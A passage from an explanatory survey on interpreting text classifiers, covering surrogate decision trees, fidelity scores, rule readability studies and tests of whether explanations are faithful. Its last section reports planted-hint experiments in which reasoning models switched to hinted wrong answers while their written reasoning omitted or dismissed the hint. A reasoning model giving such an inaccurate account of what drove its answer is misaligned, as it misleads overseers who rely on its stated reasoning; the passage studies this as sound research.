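So the surrogate makes about half of the possible improvement on chance. Always answering "ordinary" gives a kappa of 0.

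It also helps to calculate fidelity separately for each label, as Moradi and Samwald (2020) do in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, using only the inputs to which the model gave that label. In this example, fidelity is 47% (7 of 15) for spam and 98% (83 of 85) for ordinary messages. The surrogate therefore misses more than half of the messages the filter blocks, which are probably the ones the manager most wanted to know about.

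A surrogate that called everything spam would score 100% on the spam figure. An F1 score calculated against the filter's labels avoids this problem by also counting the two false alarms, and comes to 0.58. With only 15 spam labels, none of these figures is precise. A 95% confidence interval for the 47% runs from about 25% to 70%, so the manager should test far more than 100 messages.

### Single words and groups of words

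Most words appear in few texts. A tree with five levels can test at most 31 different words, and a typical text may contain none of them. The tree puts all such texts in the same leaf, even if the model treats them very differently. A bigger tree would copy the model better, but Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, cite earlier work in which closely copying a text classifier needed hundreds of rules. They also point out that a single word out of context may not mean much to a reader.

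To fix this, they test groups of related words, which they call metafeatures. A standard technique, non-negative matrix factorization, finds words that tend to occur in the same texts. The program assigns each word to the group where it has the most weight, then scores a text on each group, roughly by the share of the text's words in that group. If one group consisted of "free", "won", "prize", "claim" and "cash", the cruise message would score 3 ÷ 14, or 0.21. The tree could then test whether the score is above 0.1, which would also catch messages that mention a cash prize but don't use the word "free".

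Ramon and colleagues tried this on nine datasets, with trees of at most five levels. Grouping raised fidelity by 6 points on average. However, only two of the datasets consist of text. The other seven record behaviour, such as which films people watched or which Facebook pages they liked. The table shows both text datasets and two of the others. All figures are percentages, and F1 measures agreement on the class named in the first column.

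| Dataset and class | Share in the class | Fidelity, single features | Fidelity, groups | F1, single features | F1, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets: positive | 16.1 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Newsgroup posts: atheism | 4.2 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| Facebook likes: gender | 32.4 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 41.4 | 68.0 |
| Flickr pictures: popular | 36.9 | 63.2 | 83.7 | 0.8 | 78.1 |

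Grouping made almost no difference on the tweets and slightly lowered fidelity on the newsgroup posts. Across the nine datasets, it helped most where the best group was much more informative than the best single feature. On tweets about airlines, single words such as "thanks" may already do well without grouping.

The table also shows why fidelity needs correcting. The highest figure, 96.4%, is barely above the roughly 96% that a surrogate would get by never predicting "atheism". On the Flickr pictures, the tree with single features had a fidelity of 63% even though it had learned practically nothing.

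The groups may not be readable either. The best setting for the newsgroup posts sorted 41,356 words into 70 groups, an average of about 590 words each. A reader has to guess what such a group means from its highest-weighted words, and Ramon and colleagues did not test whether people can. Using groups also made the choice of features less stable on both text datasets. When they refitted the tree on resampled tweets, two trees shared on average 33% of their features if built from single words, but only 18% if built from groups. The opaque model in these experiments was logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, so the results are little evidence of how well groups would capture a language model's use of word order.

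Moradi and Samwald combine words rather than group them, looking for small sets of words that are associated with a particular label from the model. In one example, a neural network sorted questions by topic. For the topic "substance", the word "solid" scored 0.78 and "liquid" scored 0.80, but the two together scored 1.0. The pair appeared in only 3% of the questions that got this label, so the perfect score may depend on one or two questions.

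### Logic programs from local explanations

Agiollo and colleagues' method, GELPE, uses local explanations only to choose which words a decision tree may test. It runs one explanation method, such as LIME, on many texts and averages each word's scores for each label. It keeps the top 50 to 250 words per label and adds pairs of those words that occur close together in a fixed order. It then marks which of these words and pairs each text contains, fits a CART tree to BERT's labels, and writes out the leaves as an ordered list of rules, or logic program.

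The best programs reached a fidelity of about 95% on tweets about protests in Baltimore, 94.0% on YouTube spam and 91.8% on SMS spam, but only 76.8% on tweets about the 2016 US election and 62.6% on tweets about Hurricane Sandy. The tweet labels were moral values such as care, fairness and loyalty, which people can express without any typical word. Agiollo and colleagues did not correct fidelity for chance agreement. About 87% of the SMS messages are ordinary, and BERT labels nearly all messages correctly, so always answering "ordinary" would agree with BERT about 87% of the time. The programs built from SHAP explanations did no better than this on SMS spam.

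Higher fidelity usually required more rules:

| Dataset | Local method and K | Fidelity (%) | Rules | Average tests per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | SHAP, 50 | 43.2 | 14 | 5.2 |
| YouTube spam | LIME, 50 | 88.0 | 32 | 6.7 |
| YouTube spam | LIME, 150 | 94.0 | 57 | 9.4 |
| Election tweets | SHAP, 250 | 70.5 | 16 | 4.1 |
| Election tweets | LIME, 50 | 73.6 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Election tweets | Plain gradient, 250 | 76.8 | 369 | 17.9 |

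On the election tweets, increasing the number of rules from 16 to 369 gained about 6 points. Hardly anyone could follow 369 rules with 18 tests each, so the 16-rule program is probably the better explanation, although its answer differs from BERT's on three tweets in ten.

The 32-rule program for YouTube is more manageable. It recognises spam by words such as "subscribe", the misspelling "suscribe" and "org", which comes from links. But its last rule labels every remaining comment as spam.

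Agiollo and colleagues suggest that fidelity can show which local methods are more reliable, and they favour LIME. Their results are mixed, since LIME did best on YouTube spam but gradient methods did better on SMS spam. The argument also has a gap, because a word is useful to the tree if it predicts BERT's label, whether or not BERT relies on it. A method that picked out words typical of spam without using BERT at all could therefore score well too.

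### Why agreement doesn't reveal the model's reasons

Suppose the filter responds to the word "click" but not to "here". In the office's mail, nearly every message with one of these words contains the other, so a tree that tests for "here" agrees with the filter almost perfectly. The manager reads the tree and rewrites "click here for the minutes" as "click below for the minutes", but the filter still blocks the message because it contains "click".

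Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, found something similar with real models. They trained a random forest, an opaque combination of many trees, on four tabular datasets about people. One program built a surrogate rule set from the forest's outputs. Another, JRip, a version of Cohen's RIPPER, learned rules from the correct labels without access to the forest. JRip's rules still agreed with the forest more often than the surrogate's did on all four datasets. Agreement was 95.7% for JRip and 94.2% for the surrogate on census records, and JRip led by 2 to 5 points on the others.

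The comparison favours JRip, which was trained on 80% of the data while the surrogate was trained on 20%. Even so, rules that have no connection with the forest can match its outputs very well, because both learned to predict the same thing. The two rule sets also used different conditions. To predict a high income, one surrogate rule required an age from 41 to 49 and a working week of at least 57 hours, while one of JRip's required a married person with large capital gains. Agreement with the forest's outputs can't show which rule set, if either, resembles how the forest reaches them.

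Fidelity is also an average, so rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose the filter passes any message that mentions a certain supplier, whatever else it contains. If the supplier's name appears in 3 messages out of 1,000, a surrogate that misses this exception loses at most 0.3 percentage points of fidelity. A spammer who discovered the exception could get any message through by mentioning the supplier, and the manager would not find the exception in the tree.

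A fidelity figure holds only for texts like those in the test. If spammers start writing "tap here", the tree that tests for "here" will label their messages spam, while the filter, which reacts to "click", will let them through. The company that runs the filter may also replace its model. Either change requires a new fidelity measurement on recent mail and probably a new surrogate.

### Using the surrogate instead of the model

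The office could also switch off the language model and let the tree sort the mail. The tree then becomes an interpretable-by-design classifier, and the office can judge it by how often its labels are correct. It no longer matters that the tree tests for "here" when the language model relied on "click".

Fidelity only sets limits on the tree's accuracy. Suppose the filter labels 96 of the 100 fresh messages correctly and the tree disagrees with it on 10. In the worst case, the filter is right about all 10, and the tree gets 86 right. In the best case, all four of the filter's mistakes are among the 10, and the tree gets 94 right. To compare their accuracy, the manager needs to check only those 10 messages by hand, because the two programs give the same labels to the other 90.

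A rule set or tree is sometimes more accurate than the model it approximates. On ratings from a dating site, Ramon and colleagues report that logistic regression predicted users' gender with 82.7% accuracy, while a small tree trained on its outputs reached 94.4%. They sensibly conclude that one should check whether a small tree does just as well before explaining an opaque model. However, their figures for this dataset need checking, because they also report a tree with 93.1% fidelity and 99.6% accuracy, which is impossible. A tree that disagrees with the regression on 6.9% of users can be at most 6.9 points more accurate, so its accuracy cannot exceed 89.6%.

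Craven and Shavlik found that training a tree on a model's outputs was worthwhile even if the aim was only to have a good tree. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than a standard learner's on all four tasks, though the difference on one could be due to chance. On the heart records, the network got 84.5% right, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and the standard tree 71.0%. In Mahya and Fürnkranz's experiments, the rules learned from correct labels were more accurate than the surrogate on every dataset, but they were learned from four times as much data. Training on an opaque model's outputs probably helps most when correct labels are scarce and unlabelled texts are plentiful.

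RuleChef, which has a language model write and revise rules, can learn from another model in this way. It records the questions a working model receives and the labels that model gives, then writes rules from those records. Kovács and colleagues tried this "observation mode" on the bank customers' questions, with five intents and a model that was right 98% of the time. After 50 recorded answers, RuleChef had 40 rules, which matched about half of the test questions and labeled 96% of those correctly. The other questions still go to the language model, so a rule fully explains only about half of the labels. Kovács and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the test had only 200 questions.

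Replacing the model with rules can also reduce computation if the rule set is small. In tests by Agiollo and colleagues without a graphics processor, BERT took 0.066 seconds per YouTube comment, while the 32-rule program took 0.004 seconds and used about 3% as much energy. On the election tweets, a program with 131 rules took 0.087 seconds per tweet, more than three times as long as BERT.

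## Making rules and trees readable, and measuring it

Rules can be hard to read, as with the 369-rule copy of BERT. One reason is the number of facts the reader has to check, which depends on the classifier's form as well as its size.

### How many facts a reason needs

A full tree with four levels has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 questions. Someone checking why one message went to spam has to read only four of them, but someone approving the whole filter has to read all 15.

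A decision list can be longer than it looks because each rule applies only if the earlier ones have failed, as Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) point out in *RuleMatrix*. If every rule has two tests, a reader checking the tenth rule must find at least one false test in each of the nine earlier rules, then confirm both tests of the tenth. That can take 11 facts, although the tenth rule shows only two.

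An unordered rule set has a similar problem with its default label. Suppose ten spam rules each require two words, and no word appears in more than one rule. The presence of two words can explain a spam label, but explaining a "not spam" label takes ten missing words, one from each rule. The explanation "no rule matched" is shorter only because it omits which words were missing.

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, argue that both kinds of decision need short reasons. They call a type of classifier interpretable if there is a small number k such that k facts are always enough to guarantee the label, whatever else the input contains. The three-word spam tree from the start meets this standard with k = 2:

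- spam = ("free" and not "meeting") or ("click" and not "free")
- ordinary = ("free" and "meeting") or (not "free" and not "click")

A formula of this kind, which joins tests into groups with "and" and joins the groups with "or", is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Cooper and colleagues show that every decision has a reason of at most k facts exactly when both labels have a DNF formula with at most k tests per group. A tree with k levels always meets this condition, because each path to a leaf forms one group. Decision lists, weighted sums and neural networks may not meet it, because the number of facts needed to explain a decision can grow with the number of features.

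Readers often want to know what would have changed the label. If every label has a reason made up of at most k facts, then k changes are always enough to flip it. Copying the facts that make any ordinary message ordinary into the cruise message would make the cruise message ordinary too. In this case, adding "meeting" is enough. But a label that takes few changes to flip can still need a long reason. If a filter called a message spam whenever it contained an odd number of words from a list of 50, one change would always flip the label, but a full reason would have to cover all 50 words.

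Other classifiers besides trees can also have short reasons for their labels. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains at least two of "free", "prize" and "click". Two facts always explain the label, since either two of the words are present or two are absent. A decision tree for the same filter has to check the third word whenever exactly one of the first two is present. Cooper and colleagues propose another family of formulas with short reasons and report that its accuracy is competitive with that of decision trees.

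Short reasons don't guarantee a small classifier, though. The proven limit is kᵏ groups per label, which is 4 when k is 2 and 256 when k is 4. The theory also assumes that every fact is equally easy to check, so it doesn't help a reader who can't understand the tests.

### Rewriting a bad rule

Suppose the seventh rule in a spam list looks like this:

```
7. otherwise, if
     (weight("click") > 0.031 and weight("regards") <= 0.12
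      and not (weight("minutes") > 0.05 or weight("agenda") > 0.04))
     or (weight("prize") > 0.08 and weight("claim") > 0.02)
   -> spam
```

It has six thresholds and a "not" that applies to an "or", and it depends on six earlier rules. An editor could improve it in six steps:

1. **Cap the size.** There is no point in polishing a rule that the classifier can do without. The editor limits the depth of the tree or the number of rules, then checks how many labels change. Hiding rules is a weaker remedy. The interface that Ming and colleagues built collapses rules that match few cases, but those rules still belong to the list.
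2. **Limit the clauses.** Rule 7 uses "and" or "or" five times, well over ACT's limit of two. It contains two separate patterns, one about clicking and one about prizes, so it should become two rules.
3. **Replace weights with plain questions.** The weight of "click" becomes "Does the message tell the reader to click a link?" The test on "regards" has no obvious meaning. The editor should look at the messages it affects, then either find the question behind it, such as whether the message names its sender, or drop it.
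4. **State the exceptions.** The tests on "minutes" and "agenda" seem to protect messages about meetings, so the new rule should say so directly. It also needs any exception that it used to inherit from the earlier rules. If rule 3 let through invoices that the reader was expecting, the new rule must mention them once it no longer depends on the order.
5. **Remove overlaps.** A message that tells the reader to click a link to claim a prize would match both new rules. Both predict spam, so the label is safe, but the reader gets two explanations. The prize rule can cover only messages without a link.
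6. **Show the path for the case at hand.** The reader sees the questions that decided this message, their answers and the words that support them.

The result is two rules that stand alone:

- If the message tells the reader to click a link, it is spam, unless the link leads to meeting papers or to an invoice the reader is expecting.
- If the message has no link but asks the reader to claim a prize, it is spam.

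For the cruise message, the reader would see:

- Does it tell the reader to click a link? Yes: "Click here to claim your cabin".
- Does the link lead to meeting papers or an expected invoice? No.
- Label: spam.

The reworded rules are a new classifier because a language model now has to answer the questions. Some labels will change, so the editor should compare both versions on archived messages.

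### Counting questions, characters and syllables

The easiest way to measure readability is to count something. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, list five common measures of a rule set's complexity: the number of features it uses, the number of rules, how much they overlap, the length of the longest rule and the number of values that each test can take. They say nobody had fully investigated how these properties affect understanding.

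For ACT, Grari and colleagues measure the average length of a question and the average number of questions per text. The table shows both averages for the most accurate version on each dataset. The last column is the product of the two averages, a rough measure of how much someone has to read to follow one decision.

| Dataset | Maximum depth | Characters per question | Questions per text | Characters per decision |
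|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 3 | 123 | 1.14 | 140 |
| IMDB | 3 | 96 | 2.28 | 218 |
| DIAGNO | 4 | 81 | 3.06 | 246 |
| BANKCHURN | 4 | 90 | 2.96 | 266 |
| JAILBREAK | 4 | 150 | 2.57 | 386 |

Grari and colleagues observe that datasets with longer questions tend to have shorter paths, since one long question can combine several features. JAILBREAK's explanations are more than 50% longer than those for DIAGNO, the tuberculosis task, although JAILBREAK would look easier if judged by the number of questions alone.

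Question length and tree depth don't measure how clear the questions are. ACT's neutral starting question contains no information about tuberculosis. It has 87 characters by the researchers' count, more than the average question in the finished DIAGNO trees, but an equally uninformative question could easily be shorter. Depth also doesn't distinguish a three-level tree that tests the weights of "our" and "any" from a three-level tree about symptoms.

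Readability formulas measure the wording instead. The best known is Flesch reading ease, in which a higher score means easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

| Question | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it bad? | 3 | 3 | 119 |
| Does the message press the reader to click or pay? | 10 | 12 | 95 |
| Does the patient have tuberculosis? | 5 | 10 | 33 |

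The formula gives its best score to the vaguest question and its worst to one that any doctor would understand at once. Replacing "click or pay" with "click and pay" changes which messages match but leaves the score at 95. The formula suits longer passages better than single questions, and even there it measures only style. In her doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, Atanasova (2022) edits fact-checking explanations by reordering, inserting, deleting and paraphrasing. She reports automatic readability results separately from people's judgements of the explanations' quality, which is sensible because an explanation can be easy to read and still be poor.

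### Testing whether people can use the rules

A better test of understanding is to give people a task, such as predicting the label the classifier will give a new message, finding cases where it is likely to be wrong, or answering questions about what would change a label. Predicting the label measures simulatability most directly.

Prior knowledge can spoil such a test. Most people would guess that the cruise message is spam without looking at the tree, so a right answer is weak evidence that they understood it. When Yuan and colleagues piloted rules about diabetes, participants could answer from intuition. The researchers therefore renamed features such as age and body mass index after minerals and told participants that the rules predicted an invented disease. The words in a spam test are hard to disguise, but the test can include messages with surprising labels. For example, the small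 tree labels "Free parking tomorrow" as spam, which few people would predict without following the tree.

In their main study, Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303. Each person saw the same 18 rules in one of four layouts. One was an ordinary list of text. The others put each feature in its own column, which for the spam tree would look like this:

| "free" | "meeting" | "click" | Label |
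|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | | ordinary |
| yes | no | | spam |
| no | | yes | spam |
| no | | no | ordinary |

One set of questions asked for the most common prediction among rules that matched, for example, a person with high calcium. People took a little over 40 seconds per question with the text list and about 19 seconds less with columns. Other questions gave a prediction and asked for the most common value of a feature. People answered those 7 seconds faster with columns when the tests were written as symbols, and 11 seconds faster when the tests were drawn as graphics. Average accuracy was always within three percentage points of accuracy with the text list. Columns help people find things in a rule set faster, but they take up more space. The study didn't ask people to apply the rules to a new case, so it doesn't show whether columns help with that.

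Ming and colleagues asked people to apply rules. Their interface gives each feature a column and includes a diagram of how many cases each rule catches and how many pass to the next. Nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science, used it to study 20 rules that approximated a neural network for diabetes. They answered 120 of 126 questions correctly. They predicted the network's output correctly all 18 times, and gave 17 of 18 correct answers about which rule covered the cases where the network was most likely to be wrong. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the interface. Both errors in matching a rule to its written description came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29". A phrase like "older than 29" would probably have prevented them.

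People without technical training find trees harder. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 such people in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, about decisions such as pricing a house or checking their risk of diabetes, and showed them sample explanations on cards. Some liked written rules because they resembled a human explanation, but several participants found even a two-level tree with two features confusing. Some thought the rules were instructions that people had given the AI. Many looked only for the branch that applied to their case, and a few suggested trimming the rest, which supports the first and last steps of the editing procedure.

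A rule can also be too short. One participant in the study by Jin and colleagues complained that a rule for identifying a bird was so broad that it could apply to many other birds. A longer rule may therefore seem more convincing because it is more specific, even if the extra conditions don't improve its predictions. The interviews recorded only what people thought of the explanations, so we can't tell from them whether anyone would have used a longer rule more accurately.

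What people like and what helps them can differ. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, tested this with 231 people and a simulated car on a motorway. Each person watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, then did the same for four more with an explanation of the car's decision procedure. The explanation was a tree, a written description, a simplified and indented description, or a piece of program code. Each correct answer added the person's stated confidence, from 0.2 to 1, to the score, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The researchers then calculated

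improvement = score with the explanation − score without it

Everyone did the task without an explanation first, so practice may have raised the later scores, but this should have affected all four groups alike. Compared with people given the simplified text, those given the tree got an estimated 1.3 more of the four later predictions right and improved by an estimated 2.5 points more. People still rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Program code also led to more improvement than the simplified text, although one participant called the code "functionally useless".

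Participants with little experience of computing, however, got better prediction scores with the simplified text than with either the tree or the code. This fits the interviews by Jin and colleagues, so an office manager and a programmer may need different versions of the same explanation. Ming and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which decision tables were the best format for rules, but say that other studies had different results.

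None of these experiments tested a text classifier, and Grari and colleagues did not test ACT's trees on readers. When a language model answers a tree's questions, a reader who wants to predict the label must also predict the model's answers. If the reader and the model agree on each question 90% of the time, and agreement on one question is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on all three questions of a path 0.9³ = 73% of the time. The reader may still reach the same label by a different path, but shorter paths give them fewer chances to disagree. A test with readers should therefore record their answer to each question as well as the label they predict.

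### When a language model paraphrases the tree

Many people prefer prose, so a designer might keep the tree and have a language model describe it. Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, using a four-level tree that classifies network traffic as harmless or threatening. They gave GPT-4 the tree, the path for one case and descriptions of the features, and told it to explain the decision in simple terms. For comparison, a program filled in a template with one sentence for each test on the path.

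Ten people, half with a background in machine learning and half in security, read the explanations and took a quiz. Each question changed one feature of a case and asked whether the outcome would be the same, with "true", "false" and "unsure" as the possible answers. The average score was 17.3 out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations, 39.5% higher than the 12.4 with the template sentences. People also rated GPT-4's text as more readable and of higher quality.

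The result is less impressive than the percentage makes it sound. Guessing true or false at random would average 12.5, so people with the template sentences did no better than chance. Scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 6 points among only ten people. The study compared two kinds of prose, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with a drawing of the tree.

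Whoever writes this type of quiz has to run the tree on the changed message to get the right answer, because a new path doesn't always lead to a new label. Without the word "free", the cruise message would take a different path through the small tree, but the tree would still label it spam because it contains "click".

A paraphrase is a new explanation, and it can be wrong even when the tree is perfectly clear. Ziems and colleagues say that their quiz measures what readers understand and not whether the explanation is correct. A badly wrong paraphrase would probably lower the scores, but a small error could go unnoticed. Consider this description of the three-word spam tree:

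"The filter blocks messages that contain 'free' or 'click', unless they mention a meeting."

The sentence is short and sounds right, but it gives a different label from the tree for one of the eight possible combinations of the three words. When a message contains "click" and "meeting" but not "free", as in "Click here to join the meeting", the tree labels it as spam, while the sentence implies that the filter will let it through. A designer can find such errors by having someone label test cases from the paraphrase alone, then comparing those labels with the tree's. For a small tree of word tests, the cases can cover every combination. For a larger tree, they should at least reach every leaf and include some that differ by a single answer.

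A paraphrase can lead to the same labels as the tree and still contain errors. Ziems and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to add background knowledge about why a feature matters, and readers rated it highly for this. The tree contains only tests and labels, so somebody has to check those added reasons against another source. Ziems and colleagues also found that explanations got worse as trees grew deeper and prompts longer, so paraphrasing a large tree is a poor substitute for pruning it.

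## Testing whether an explanation of a language model is faithful

A user can check the explanation of a word-test tree by running the code. To check an explanation of a language model, the user has to change the message and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Explanations that highlight words are the easiest to test this way, because they show exactly what to change.

### Remove the highlighted words, then keep only them

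Suppose the spam filter gives a probability of 0.92 to "Your mailbox is full. Verify the password today or lose access", and a program highlights "verify" and "password". The office manager can run two tests.

- **Comprehensiveness** is how far the probability falls without the highlighted words. If it falls to 0.35, comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. A large number is good.
- **Sufficiency** is how well the highlighted words do on their own. If the filter gives "verify password" a probability of 0.85, the sufficiency gap is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. A small number is good.

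The tests measure different things, so a highlight can pass one and fail the other. If "lose access" is also enough to produce a high probability, removing "verify" and "password" will hardly lower it. Comprehensiveness will then be low even though the sufficiency gap is small, because the highlights omit a phrase that is sufficient by itself. If removing the highlighted words lowers the probability a lot but the sufficiency gap is also large, this suggests that the filter relies on those words together with others.

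Both tests produce broken text, as LIME's deletions do. The first leaves "Your mailbox is full. The today or lose access", and the second keeps only two of the 11 words, so the probability may change no matter which words are removed.

### Compare the highlights with random words

The manager therefore needs to compare the highlighted words with other pairs. The message has 11 different words, which make 54 other pairs. Suppose that removing "verify" and "password" lowers the probability more than removing 53 of those pairs does. The highlighted words then clearly matter to the filter's prediction. But suppose the filter also classifies almost any two-word fragment as spam, so that "verify password" scores higher than only 33 of the other pairs. That is 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so the gap of 0.07 means very little, even though it looks impressive.

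Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a testing method around this comparison, which they released in March. ICE keeps the highest-scoring fifth of a text's tokens and calculates

share retained = (score with only those tokens − score for an empty input) ÷ (score for the whole text − score for an empty input)

If the filter gives an empty message a spam probability of 0.78, the share retained in the example is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (0.92 − 0.78), or one half. ICE then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that retain less than the highlighted tokens do. ICE classifies an explanation as faithful if its win rate is above 60% and as worse than random if it is below 50%.

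A high win rate on a single text can still be luck. ICE also calculates

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) ÷ (number of random sets + 1)

In the paper's example, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a film review did better than 46 of 50 random sets of words. Basu and Chakraborty describe this as strong faithfulness. If the other four sets did at least as well as the chosen words, p is 5 ÷ 51, or about 0.10, so a random choice would do as well about one time in ten. Averages over many texts are more informative than a single example.

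Basu and Chakraborty calculated such averages for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were classifying short film reviews, long film reviews and news topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each model and task was tested with highlights from attention and from gradients, which made 56 settings of up to 500 texts each. When ICE deleted the other tokens, the win rate was below 50% in 18 settings.

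Gradients account for 14 of the 18 failures, and they failed in half of their settings. They often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. But nine of the 18 failures are marginal, with win rates between 45% and 50%. ICE counts a tie as a loss, so even randomly chosen highlights would score slightly below 50%. It is therefore fair to call GPT-2's 29.5% on sentence pairs worse than random, but not a win rate of 49.6%.

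These results also don't cover every kind of highlight. The attention scores were averages over all the layers, and the 56 settings did not include LIME or SHAP. In a smaller test on BERT, LIME retained more of the prediction than three other methods on short film reviews (0.62), but the plain gradient did much better than LIME on long ones (0.52 against 0.18). A manager can't assume a method that worked on text messages will also work on long emails.

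### Replace the missing words as a second check

Comparing with random words doesn't fully solve the problem of broken text, because the model may react differently to different fragments. ICE therefore has a second version of the test, which fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens typical of a label. This preserves the text's length, but the result is still unnatural. In the film-review example, "gorgeous seductive" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

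The choice can reverse the verdict. These are average win rates for attention, in per cent:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Switching methods moved five of the 28 attention settings across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and trusting a verdict more when the two agree. That seems sensible, although both results could be wrong in the same direction. Filler symbols are a poor third option for models of this type. On 100 short reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but only about 13% with fillers.

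The share of tokens used and the wording of the prompt also affect the results. On German customer comments, GPT-2's attention won 47% of comparisons when the top tenth of the tokens was used and 67% when the top half was used. Rewording the prompt for sentence pairs moved the win rate of GPT-2's gradients from 15% to 69%. GPT-2 did only about as well as chance on that task, so the size of the change may be unusual, but the manager should still test the filter with the same prompt it uses in practice.

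Measuring agreement with people cannot replace these tests. For three models, Basu and Chakraborty compared each text's win rate with the overlap between the model's highlights and the words that people had marked as important. The correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 texts per model, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship but would have detected a strong one. This result casts doubt on scoring highlights by how well they match people's choices, as Mihaila and colleagues did for LIME-LLM.

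The main drawback is the amount of computation. Testing one message for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with 50 random sets and both ways of filling the gaps, takes about 200 runs of the model. The manager would do better to test a sample of messages than every explanation.

### Plant a hint and look for it in the explanation

A written explanation often gives reasons that don't correspond to particular words, so there may be nothing obvious to delete. A tester can instead add something to the input that is likely to influence the model, then look for it in the explanation. For the spam filter, the procedure might be:

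1. Run the filter on the cruise message, which it labels as spam.
2. Add the line "The IT department has already checked this message" and run it again.
3. If the label changes to ordinary, read the new explanation.
4. If the explanation talks about a friendly tone and a clear request but not about the IT department, it has left out something that changed the label.

Step 3 matters because a faithful explanation need not mention a hint that made no difference. As a control, the tester should also add a neutral sentence, such as "The weather was fine on Tuesday", to the same messages, because adding any sentence will change some labels.

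*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports this type of test on 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a professor's suggestion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and information in the question's metadata. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of nearly 30,000 combinations of question, hint and model.

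The written chains of thought did not acknowledge the hint in 30% of the 10,276 cases according to the strictest of three detectors, and in 17% according to the most generous. Under the strictest detector, the rate for individual models ranged from 10% to 60%.

Young's breakdown also gives a more cautious figure of 1,069 cases, or about 10%, in which neither of these two detectors found a mention of the hint. Both may have missed the same vague references, and some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Even so, a reader who relied on the written reasoning would have missed a probable cause of the answer in many cases.

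An explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about everything it mentions. Young cites Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is reasonable if the hint only led the model to a good argument, but it is weaker here because every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

### The result depends on who reads the explanation

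Somebody has to decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. With 10,276 cases that is too much reading for one person, so Young used three automatic detectors on the same texts:

- A program that searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same program, followed by a vote among three language models whenever it found nothing, gave 82.6%.
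- Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It gave 69.7%.

The overall figures hide much larger differences between types of hint. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each of the last two detectors counted as acknowledging the hint.

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion from a person | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
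| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

(Young's figures for the pattern search need checking. Its results for the five types of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. The totals for the other two detectors do match their breakdowns.)

Most of the disagreement comes from explanations that mention the hint and then dismiss it. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes that the answer is also B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

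Young considers both readings defensible. But if a faithful explanation is one that reflects what caused the model's answer, the stricter reading seems better here. The model's answer was different without the professor's hint, so the explanation that it reached B independently is probably false. The looser reading is still useful to someone who only wants to be warned that a hint was present.

Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes more lenient than the pattern search. It counted a remark about the "expected format" as a reference to metadata, while the pattern search missed the remark. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so it is unclear how often either detector was wrong.

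The choice of detector also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the detector that used patterns and a vote, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Results are even harder to compare between papers. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's own figures for that model are 74.8% and 94.8%. The studies used different prompts, model versions and detectors, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the model improved.

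Measures of faithfulness can also disagree in tests without planted hints. Dhaini and colleagues ranked models' written explanations by two published measures to choose the most faithful ones as examples for prompts. The two measures could differ substantially, and the choice between them affected which explanations went into the prompt. A claim that an explanation is "90% faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the exact test.

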